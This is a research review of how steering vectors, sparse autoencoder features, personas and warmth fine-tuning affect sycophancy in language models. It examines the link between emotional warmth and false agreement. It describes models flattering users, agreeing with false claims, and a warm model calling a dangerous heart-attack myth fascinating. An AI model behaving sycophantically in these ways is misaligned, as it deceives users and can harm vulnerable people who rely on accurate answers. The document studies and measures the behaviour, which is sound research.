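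In Qwen, however, the residual lowered sycophancy only to about 18%, from about 20% without steering. This drop is smaller than the standard error, which is about four points for a 20% rate on 100 prompts, so it is safer to conclude that the residual no longer raised sycophancy.

### What the reversal shows

Suppose sycophancy depends linearly on the activations. Let P be the change in sycophancy from one unit of steering along the positive-emotion vector, K the change from one unit along the approval-seeking vector, and c the cosine between the two. If we subtract the overlap from the approval-seeking vector and rescale what remains to length 1, steering one unit along the residual changes sycophancy by

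(K − cP) ÷ √(1 − c²)

This is negative exactly when K is smaller than cP. The residual therefore lowers sycophancy whenever the approval-seeking vector raises it by less than expected from its overlap with positive emotion. The table shows the results for c = 0.74 and P = 10.

| Effect of approval-seeking (K) | Effect of its residual | Effect of the positive-emotion residual |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
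| +7.4 | 0 | +6.7 |
| +5 | −3.6 | +9.4 |

In the last row, approval-seeking still raises sycophancy by 5 points, even though its residual lowers sycophancy. The reversal means that positive emotion raises sycophancy more than 1/c times as much as approval-seeking does (1/c is 1.35 here), not that steering a model towards approval-seeking is harmless.

The result for the positive-emotion residual adds no further information under this model. If K is less than cP, then cK must be less than P, so the positive-emotion residual must raise sycophancy.

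The cosine between the two vectors is also uncertain. The study gives 0.74 for Qwen and 0.72 for Gemma, but describes these as overlaps between approval-seeking and positive valence, the general axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotion. The experimenters subtracted the average of the happy, loving and proud vectors. Even if that average had a cosine of 0.95 with the valence axis, its cosine with approval-seeking in Qwen could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.91.

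If 0.74 is roughly right, the experimenters could test the linear explanation. Raising Qwen's sycophancy from 20% to 80% is a change of 2.77 in log-odds. For the approval-seeking residual to lower sycophancy, the positive-emotion vector at the same strength would have to raise the log-odds by at least 3.75, which would take Qwen above 91%. In Gemma, it would have to take the rate above 78%. If the positive-emotion vector has a weaker effect than this, the reversal must come from nonlinear processing in later layers.

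The stance label also mixes validation with agreement, because the judge called a reply sycophantic if it validated *or* agreed with a false or questionable premise. A reply telling someone with a delusion that his fear is understandable might get this label without endorsing the delusion. Part of the rise in sycophancy under positive emotion could therefore be emotional validation. A person reading a sample of the replies could settle this, but a single language model did all the judging.

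### Removing sycophancy also removed warmth

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered both warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B. To find a warmth direction, they had other models write 1,000 sets of replies, each giving the same answer at five levels of warmth from very cold to very warm. The facts, the advice and the degree of agreement with the user had to stay the same within a set. They derived the sycophancy direction from an existing set of opinion questions.

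In this test, the researchers gave the model pairs of answers and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the sycophantic one or the warm one. They did not score written replies.

| Steering | Prefers the sycophantic answer | Prefers the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, by adding the two vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
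| Both, by their new method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering away from sycophancy reduced sycophancy by 39 points, but it also reduced warmth by 35 points. Adding the warmth vector at the same time restored only 3.5 points of warmth.

Adding warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, but this seems to be only weak evidence that a model can be made warmer without agreeing more. Warmth rose by only 4.5 points, and sycophancy was already at 85%, so it had little room to rise. The experiment would have been more informative on questions where the unsteered model sided with the user about half the time.

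The new method rewrites each activation in coordinates whose axes are the two steering vectors, then sets both coordinates to chosen values so that neither adjustment undoes the other. Ogasawara and colleagues also tried adding a fixed amount to each coordinate, which did almost as well, with 42% warm choices. But adding a fixed amount to a coordinate and converting back is algebraically the same as adding the original vector. The steering direction is unchanged, so the improvement probably comes from using different steering strengths.

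Even the best method left warmth 18.5 points below its starting level. One reason may be that hardly any training examples were warm but not sycophantic, the combination the researchers wanted. The warmth direction may also partly represent length, because colder replies tended to be shorter despite attempts to control this.

### Pleasantness and intensity

Steering towards happiness may raise sycophancy, but Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found less consistent effects from steering towards pleasant emotion in general in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They used emotion vectors in Llama-3.1-8B to build perpendicular axes for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). They then steered the model along each axis while it answered three sets of multiple-choice questions in which the user had stated an opinion.

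On political questions, the model chose the user's answer 78% of the time without steering. Steering towards unpleasant emotion lowered this to 47%, as expected from the results for Qwen and Gemma. On questions about language research, however, steering towards unpleasant emotion lowered agreement from 97% to 91%, and steering towards pleasant emotion lowered it to 85%. The 97% starting rate left almost no room for an increase, but that doesn't explain why pleasant emotion caused a 12-point fall.

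Arousal had steadier effects. Steering towards calm lowered agreement on the political questions to 61%, and steering towards excitement raised it to 84%. Agreement on philosophical questions shifted in the same directions, but only by a few points each way.

Sun and colleagues suggest that emotion steering works partly by changing the probability of particular words. They tested this on refusals, where words like "can't" and "sorry" lie towards the unpleasant and calm ends of the two axes. Steering might affect agreement in a similar way, if a vector for excitement makes a reply more likely to open with an enthusiastic "yes" and the rest of the reply tends to follow from it.

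Arousal might also help explain the reversal in Qwen and Gemma. In both models, approval-seeking lies on the pleasant side of the emotion space, but in Qwen it is well separated from happy, loving and proud along the second main axis. The experimenters thought this axis might represent arousal, but did not test it against human ratings. If approval-seeking is calmer than these emotions, removing its overlap with positive emotion would leave a direction that points partly towards calm, and steering towards calm lowered agreement in Llama. This is speculative, but scoring the steered replies for arousal would be an easy way to test it.

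### Sceptics and peacekeepers

Character can be steered in the same way as emotion. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors from a ready-made library of roles. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. The paper compares these vectors, which were not designed to affect sycophancy, with a targeted vector computed from about 2,000 opinion questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer.

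They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3-32B on 300 philosophical questions in which the user first states a view. The table gives the change in the log-odds of choosing the user's answer and the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose it.

| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, rate | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
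| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

The three critical roles had 68% of the targeted vector's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Their effect on the model's actual choices was 103% of the targeted vector's in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The judge vector explains most of the gap between the two measures in Qwen, because it made the model less confident in the user's answer but seldom changed its choice.

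Random vectors of the same strength also lowered the log-odds in Qwen, by more than a third as much as the critical roles did, so part of the roles' effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. This is a reason to compare the small fall in the forum study's Qwen model with the effect of random vectors too.

To check whether a sceptical vector made the model dispute everything, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. With the sceptic or judge vector added, the replies contained the correct fact in all 16 cases, as they did without steering. This is reassuring, but eight correct replies to eight true claims are still compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. The grading, done by an AI model, was also not blinded to which vector had produced each reply.

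The researchers did not measure warmth, but one of their examples suggests that a model's tone and its multiple-choice answer can change separately. When a user spoke as the philosopher John Locke, Gemma originally called the conversation "an honor" and sided with his view of knowledge. With the sceptic vector, it wrote "I must respectfully disagree" but picked the same answer as before on the accompanying multiple-choice question.

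Steering toward agreeable roles did not produce the opposite effect. In Gemma, adding the vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator changed the log-odds by −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05. Gemma chose the user's answer about 60% of the time without steering, so there was room for an increase. Qwen's results are less informative. It already chose the user's answer 84% of the time without steering, which left less room for an increase. The tuning procedure also steered Qwen away from two of the agreeable roles, and toward the third so strongly that its text became repetitive.

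The Gemma result doesn't show that a gentler character need not agree more, because nobody checked whether these vectors made Gemma's replies gentler. They may have done very little. The vectors' geometry doesn't settle the question either. In Gemma, the judge vector has a cosine of 0.65 with the peacekeeper vector, yet it lowered the log-odds more than ten times as much.

### Agreeable personas and trait directions

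The relation between agreeableness and agreement is clearer when a prompt sets the model's persona. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each of 13 small models rated the personas on a 40-item questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The models then adopted each persona and responded to 4,950 opinions that the user invited them to agree with.

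In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation was highest in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.87. It was −0.48 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

These correlations measure how reliably agreement rises or falls with agreeableness, but not by how much. In Llama, a persona one standard deviation more agreeable than average is expected to agree about 7 percentage points more often. In GPT-OSS, such a persona is expected to agree only 1.4 points less often, because the model's personas all agreed at nearly the same rate.

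Adopting a persona also made most models agree less than they did as a plain assistant. Llama agreed 36% of the time without a persona and 5% on average with one. Even a persona two standard deviations more agreeable than average would be expected to agree only about 19% of the time. A warm character that a developer describes in detail may therefore agree less than the default assistant, although a colder version would probably agree even less.

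Shah and colleagues scored agreement by matching keywords and did not score tone or validation separately. An agreeable persona that wrote "I completely understand" before declining to take a side might have counted as agreeing, depending on the keywords. The prompts were about opinions, so the correlations also do not show whether agreeable personas endorse false claims.

Another approach is to treat sycophancy as a mixture of personality traits. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for sycophancy and the six HEXACO personality traits in four small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy direction was closest to the extraversion direction and had little or no overlap with the emotionality direction. Emotionality includes empathy and attachment to others as well as fear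 and anxiety.

This loosely fits the results for Qwen and Gemma, since extraversion includes enthusiasm and a positive view of oneself, which are similar to "happy" and "proud". The sycophancy direction was also noticeably similar to the one for honesty and humility, which is harder to explain because people who score high on that trait are less inclined to flatter. The paper attributes this similarity to modesty, but calls for more varied examples because the trait directions may be entangled.

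They propose several mixtures of traits that could cause sycophancy. For example, a model steered towards flexibility and sentimentality, and away from inquisitiveness, should agree more often with emotionally charged statements. Nobody has yet run that experiment.

### Steering what a model assumes the user wants

A model might offer comfort because it assumes the user wants comfort, and accept a claim because it assumes the user is likely to be right. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped create the ELEPHANT benchmark, tested this idea in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They asked models to score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including whether the user was seeking emotional support, was seeking information, or was right.

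They then trained probes to predict the scores from Llama's activations as it processed the user's message. They trained separate probes on scores from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-70B, for both Llama-70B and the smaller Llama-8B. They also trained Llama-8B probes on its own scores, for a total of seven combinations of steered model and scoring model. Finally, they added the probe directions to the activations while Llama generated its replies, and rated the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation and for acceptance of the user's framing.

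Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted emotional support steadily raised emotional validation in all seven combinations, but had no significant effect on acceptance of the user's framing in any of them. This is the most direct evidence so far that steering can change validation without changing something close to agreement.

A double dissociation also requires a direction that changes framing acceptance but not validation. The direction for the user being right did this in the two combinations where a Llama model had supplied its own scores. The table gives the rank correlation between steering strength and each rating, with significant results in bold.

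| Steered model | Assumption | Emotional validation | Acceptance of framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | User wants emotional support | **1.00** | −0.32 |
| Llama-70B | User is right | −0.58 | **0.93** |
| Llama-8B | User wants emotional support | **1.00** | −0.32 |
| Llama-8B | User is right | 0.11 | **0.86** |

The other five combinations do not repeat the second half of the pattern. Steering towards the user being right raised both ratings in one, raised only validation in another and had no significant effect in the remaining three. With so many combinations and assumptions, the two favourable results could be partly due to chance. The correlations also used only a handful of steering strengths, so a moderate effect could easily have missed significance. The correlations show whether a rating moved steadily in one direction, but not how far it moved. The overall effects on framing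 were small.

Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted information lowered validation in all seven combinations and framing acceptance in six. Using this direction to make a model less accepting of dubious premises would probably also make it less comforting.

Some evidence suggests that these directions represent what the user wants, but it is incomplete. The probes responded as expected to added instructions such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", with significant differences for all but two. Steering also changed the assumptions that Llama-70B stated about the user in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes, but for only 15 of 36 in Llama-8B. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect features of the user's language that accompany an assumption. For instance, an emotional-support probe could partly be measuring how distressed the message sounds.

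Whatever the assumption directions represent, steering with them lowered the quality of replies less than steering with directions trained to predict sycophancy itself. Both kinds reduced validation and the other behaviours that ELEPHANT measures, but the sycophancy directions reduced quality scores from a separate model by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10% for the assumption directions.

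A second experiment suggests why models often assume that people want reassurance. Participants read questions phrased to seek validation, such as asking whether an email "sounds okay". They thought the asker wanted comfort or reassurance 94% of the time when they imagined one person asking another, but expected this kind of support only 58% of the time when they imagined asking an AI system. Cheng and colleagues argue that models have learned from human conversation to expect that the asker wants reassurance, and apply this expectation to users who would often prefer information.

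Assumption steering had weak and inconsistent effects on whether models endorsed false claims, which is different from accepting a user's framing. It barely changed how often the models gave in on trivia questions or how well they corrected patients' mistaken beliefs about cancer. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the models slightly more likely to give in on trivia. The effect on cancer questions may have been weak partly because the models lacked the relevant knowledge, a possibility that the Cincinnati group's knowledge filter would rule out.

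## What sparse features add

Most directions in the experiments so far are averages, so a direction for warmth may also include a tendency to agree. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large dictionary, can break such a direction into parts that researchers can test one at a time.

### Two models that an average cannot tell apart

Suppose a warmth direction is a weighted sum of three features, and adding it to a model raises emotional validation by 9 percentage points and agreement by 6. The table gives invented figures for two such models.

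| Invented feature | Weight in the warmth direction | Adds to validation, both models | Adds to agreement, model A | Adds to agreement, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the user's feeling | 0.8 | +8 | 0 | +6 |
| Sides with the user | 0.5 | +1 | +6 | 0 |
| Cheerful punctuation | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole direction** | | **+9** | **+6** | **+6** |

In model A, a developer could leave out the "sides with the user" feature and keep 8 of the 9 points of validation without any extra agreement. In model B, leaving it out would lose a point of validation without reducing agreement, because agreement rises with the feature that provides the comfort. Steering with the whole direction gives the same result in both models.

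To find the weights, a researcher can run the warm and cold replies through the autoencoder and subtract each feature's average activity in the cold replies from its average in the warm ones. Running the finished direction through the autoencoder is less reliable because the autoencoder was trained on activations, not on differences between them. Its features also usually can't take negative values, so those that are stronger in cold replies would not show up.

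*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* breaks down sycophancy vectors for Phi, a small language model, and finds features that seem to track truth, an example of what an average can hide. Single features of this kind were most active on the correct answer for 56.1% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which Phi scored 68.8%. Steering with such a vector may therefore change the model's signal for truth as well as its deference to the user.

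### The praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known sparse feature for sycophancy is active on extravagant compliments, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable." Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by training three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes a test of a sycophantic praise feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, using a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses." Claude normally replied that the saying was old and well known. Holding the feature at five times its highest recorded activity made Claude call it "your new saying" and the user "an unmatched genius". Claude no longer corrected the user, so amplifying praise also produced agreement with a false claim.

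Praise and agreement separated more cleanly in the Cincinnati experiments, but praising someone for a new saying assumes the saying is new. This is also a single example, at an activity level that Claude would never reach on its own.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also lists an 'empathy / "yeah, me too"' feature under sycophancy. The feature's top examples include "I have braces, too" and "I drink, too." These speakers share an experience but don't call anyone's feelings understandable, so the feature probably doesn't represent emotional validation.

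### Features that follow flattery more than agreement

Bohacek and colleagues looked for features whose activity rises steadily as replies become more sycophantic. They started with neutral replies to users who had described themselves and asked a multiple-choice question. A model then rewrote each reply three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. Of the 65,536 features in an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, they kept those whose average activity never fell from one step to the next in either direction.

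The selected features mostly track flattery. Their combined activity had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery and 0.69 with positive sentiment, but only 0.03 each with conforming to the user's beliefs and with failing to correct false assumptions. Random sets of features correlated at least as strongly with the last two.

The rewriting probably caused this. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery rose from 1.20 in the neutral replies to 4.00 in all the sycophantic ones. Conformity to the user's beliefs was lower in the most sycophantic replies (0.96) than in the neutral ones (1.56). The model had evidently made replies more sycophantic by adding flattery, so the examples contained little extra agreement for any feature to track.

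Setting the features to zero gave an average ELEPHANT score of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a conventional steering vector and 0.33 for the best anti-sycophancy prompt. The score is the share of three behaviours (validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing) that appear in a reply, so it can't show whether the model became less agreeable or just less comforting. The advantage over the conventional vector is also uncertain, because it is about two standard errors on 50 scenarios and 0.33 was the best result from ten settings, whose scores ranged up to 0.48.

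Sparse activation fusion targets agreement more directly. For each question, it estimates how strongly the user's opinion is biasing the model, then counteracts that bias in the sparse features. According to *Sparse Activation Fusion reduces sycophancy via inference-time intervention* (2026), a second-hand summary of the original paper, the method lowered sycophancy from 63% to 39% and doubled accuracy when users held incorrect opinions. Adjusting the correction for each question makes sense, since a fixed correction could make the model contradict users who are right. But neither figure measures whether the replies stayed warm.

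Researchers disagree about how concentrated sycophancy is within a model. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used sparse autoencoders and probes to pick out the 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted it, then retrained only those. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, found sycophancy highly distributed in MedGemma-27B, a medical model that invents justifications for users' incorrect hints. Both findings could be right, because a few neurons can predict a behaviour that many others help to produce.

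### One feature that moves both behaviours

No published study seems to have compared features for emotional validation with features for agreement in the same model. Emotion researchers have also used sparse features. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), for example, used them to steer emotional expression, but expressing an emotion is not the same as validating one.

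Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, come closest to testing this separation, because they steered single features and measured both validation and agreement. However, their features represent whether the model is talking to someone, which is more basic than either behaviour. To find these features, they gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same texts with an instruction either to respond or to continue the text. They then chose the feature that was most active in responses relative to continuations, and the feature with the opposite pattern.

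The table shows the change, in percentage points, from adding each feature to the chat versions of the models. The last two columns come from ELEPHANT's open-ended questions.

| Model | Feature added | Drops a correct answer when challenged | Validates the user | Accepts the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Responding | +9.7 | +7.5 | +6.3 |
| Gemma | Continuing | −1.9 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
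| Llama | Responding | +3.3 | +10.9 | +2.6 |
| Llama | Continuing | −5.1 | −11.6 | −7.3 |

Validation and agreement rose and fell together in both models. Random features of the same strength had no such effect. Similar features had almost no consistent effect on the models before chat training, which suggests that this training links both behaviours to the presence of a user. ELEPHANT defines validation broadly, so some of the rise in validation may be agreement.

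Even so, a developer might be able to separate the behaviours if different features affect them in different proportions. Sun and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma that is more active when users speak for themselves than when they describe someone else. Adding it raised validation by 5.6 points, while dropped answers rose by only 1.4 points. If these effects simply add up, adding this feature while subtracting the responding feature at about a seventh of the strength used in the table would raise validation by 4.5 points and leave dropped answers unchanged. Acceptance of the user's framing would still rise by about 3 points. Nobody has tried this, and the effects may not simply add up.

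### Split features, absorbed features and doubtful labels

The number of features that warmth and agreement share depends partly on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for comforting people, which a larger one might split into features for comforting the grieving, the guilty and the frightened. Warmth and agreement could share the broad feature but only one of the narrow ones.

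Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general feature stops responding to certain cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. For example, a validation feature might be active for most distressed users but inactive for the mother who blames the vaccine, because a feature for parental guilt already responds to her message. Turning off the validation feature would then leave the model's reply to her unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that validation doesn't depend on that feature.

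Bohacek and colleagues argue that features that mix several concepts are unlikely to rise steadily with sycophancy, so their selection method should remove them. I doubt this works for a feature that mixes praise and agreement, because it would rise steadily if either part did.

Autoencoders also miss part of a model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders that explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% that no feature captures. Researchers usually add this remainder back unchanged when they turn features off. If part of the link between warmth and agreement lies in the remainder, turning off every feature they share will not remove it.

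Feature labels, which a language model usually writes, are another weak point. In Bohacek and colleagues' experiment, a feature that responded to flattering titles had the standard label "Digital illustration in commercial or AI art generation contexts". They relabelled it using their own examples, but the old label may have been accurate for other texts. Image prompts and extreme flattery are both full of superlatives, so the feature may simply detect those.

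A bad label can hide a relevant feature. In *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025), a language model uses a feature's description and its most activating tokens to classify whether the feature concerns sycophancy. Given the label about digital illustration, it might well classify the feature as unrelated. Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not describe what the feature does when a researcher turns it up. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines this problem.

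### AxBench and what has changed since

Templeton and colleagues found that sparse features often steered Claude successfully where simple difference directions failed, but they had computed those directions from only a few examples. *AxBench* (2025), a larger comparison, found instead that difference-in-means steered better than sparse autoencoders, and that prompting did better than either.

The benchmark tests whether a steered model can follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o gives each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that mentions baseball but doesn't follow the instruction gets an overall score of zero.

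In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels explain much of the gap. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

This partly restores the case for sparse features, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags on each forum. A researcher studying validation needs a good feature for that specific concept, which may not have one. A mention of baseball is also easier to detect than a reply that tells a grieving person their reaction makes sense without agreeing with their beliefs.

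Researchers can also steer along many directions without a sparse autoencoder. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, rescaled activations within a subspace of 100 to 150 dimensions. Across three models, this changed sycophancy and honesty by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for four other methods. They measured only agreement, and with a subspace of that size, we can't tell which parts might also represent warmth.

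### Testing the features that warmth and agreement share

Sparse features may be more useful for diagnosis than for steering a deployed model. An experimenter could measure how active each feature is in the four kinds of reply from the opening example (warm or cold, and agreeing or correcting). The shared features are those more active in warm replies than in cold ones, and also more active in agreeing replies than in correcting ones.

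The experimenter would have to confirm these features on new conversations. With 65,536 features and a one-sided 5% test for each comparison, about 164 could pass both tests by chance (65,536 × 0.05 × 0.05). Repeating the search with other autoencoders would also help, since Jørgensen and Hansen cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

The next step is to turn off only the shared features while the model answers new messages and, separately, equally active random features as a control. The messages would again include both true and false beliefs, and raters would score the replies as in the validation version of the Cincinnati experiment.

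| After turning off the shared features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| False agreement falls, validation stays | The model can comfort people without these features |
| Both fall | Comfort depends on some of the same features as agreement |
| Validation falls, false agreement stays | The shared features support comfort, and agreement has another source |
| Neither changes | The features only accompany the two behaviours, or others take over their role |

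If agreement and comfort both fall, the experimenter should turn off the shared features one at a time. A single feature may account for most of the agreement but little of the comfort, as in invented model A.

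## Fine-tuning for warmth, and the dispute over its cost in accuracy

Developers who want a friendlier assistant usually train the model instead of steering it. In 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality over concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. Two research teams have since measured how much accuracy models lose when trained for warmth, and they disagree about whether warmth causes the loss.

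Both teams measured warmth or empathy, factual accuracy and some form of agreement with the user, but neither scored emotional validation separately. Their results are therefore about whether a generally warmer model makes more mistakes and agrees with users more.

### Rewriting ordinary conversations to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They sorted the conversations into six types, including factual questions, technical requests and refusals, and sampled equally from each type to get 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

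GPT-4o then rewrote every reply to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend. It was instructed to keep all the facts while adding empathy, reassurance, informal language and the word "we", and "acknowledging and validating [the user's] feelings". Emotional validation was therefore one of several changes, and many of these conversations probably contained no feelings to validate.

The team fine-tuned five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models at that point. Their warmth score compares the probability that GPT-2, a small older model, assigns to a text after phrases like "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

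The models gave free-text answers to questions with known answers. The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o passed an answer if any part of it contained the correct information, so friendly padding alone would not count as an error.

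### An average of 7 points and a headline of 10 to 30

Warmth fine-tuning raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests. The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message adds | Extra errors after warmth fine-tuning (points) |
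|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports increases of 10 to 30 points. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate". These figures come from the same experiments as the averages. The averages pool five very different models, while the press release's figure describes the combinations of model and message that did worst.

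The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) lists each model's accuracy under 18 conditions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only about 2 to 8 points. Qwen's fell by 5 to 27.5 points, and fell most when a sad user stated a false belief. The loss was 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, and nearly all of those involved Qwen or Mistral-Small. A range that starts at 10 therefore overstates the effect on a typical question, though it is a reasonable warning for cases where a susceptible model talks to an unhappy user.

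### How much of the loss is agreement

The press release also describes warm models as 40% more likely to "validate" false beliefs, where "validate" means epistemic agreement. The 40% is a relative increase. When the user stated a false belief, the original models were wrong about a quarter of the time, and warmth fine-tuning added 11 percentage points.

Sycophantic agreement explains less than half of that 11-point drop in accuracy. A warm model that gets a question wrong when the user suggests no answer will usually also get it wrong when the user suggests a wrong one. According to the preprint, warmth fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false one, so the false belief accounts for only about 3.4 points.

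The next table gives the preprint's figures for how much accuracy each model lost, in percentage points, when the user added a false belief.

| Model | Plain question, original | Plain question, warm | Sad user, original | Sad user, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.0 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral-Small | 7.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| Llama-70B | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
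| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 6.2 |

On plain questions, warmth fine-tuning roughly doubled the effect of a user's false belief in three of the five models. When the user was sad, it increased the effect in four. Llama-70B became less accurate but no more likely to accept the user's false belief.

The rest of the accuracy loss occurred when users had stated no belief for the model to agree with. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. A warm model replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". The model treated a dangerous myth as an interesting idea, without validating a feeling or endorsing anything the user had claimed.

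### Checking for other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training text contains, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on the MMLU exam and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the others, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

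The team also made cold versions of Qwen, Llama-70B and GPT-4o by fine-tuning them on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. According to the preprint's appendix, GPT-4o wrote the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes it introduced while adding warmth should mostly appear in both sets.

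The team also tested system prompts that told models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. The accuracy losses were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. In the preprint, Qwen lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, while Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions. Shah and colleagues likewise found that the effect of an agreeable persona depends on the model.

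The cold control is the most important of these, but it has gaps. The team trained no cold version of Mistral-Small, one of the two worst-affected models, or of Llama-8B, the only model that showed signs of general damage. GPT-4o's cold version had a lower learning rate than its warm one, which makes each weight update smaller, so it may have changed less for that reason alone. The team also acknowledges that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth.

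Refusals may also have skewed the comparison, because the team left them out of the scoring on every test except disinformation. The original Llama-70B refused 4.5% of the medical questions, and the warm version refused only 0.4%. If the extra questions the warm version answered were hard ones, they would raise its error rate, but by no more than about 4 points on that test.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language and evasion may occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Alternatively, the people who rated replies during earlier training may have rewarded warmth over correctness. In either case, the link already exists in the model, and warmth fine-tuning strengthens it. Repeating the experiment on models that have never been trained on human ratings would help distinguish between these causes.

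### The control that kept the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that none of these checks used the original ShareGPT replies. Models can lose skills when they are trained on text unlike the tasks they later face, a problem known as distribution shift. ShareGPT chats are long and meandering, while the tests are single questions with short answers. To measure the effect of warmth, researchers need to compare the warm model with one trained on the same chats in their original tone.

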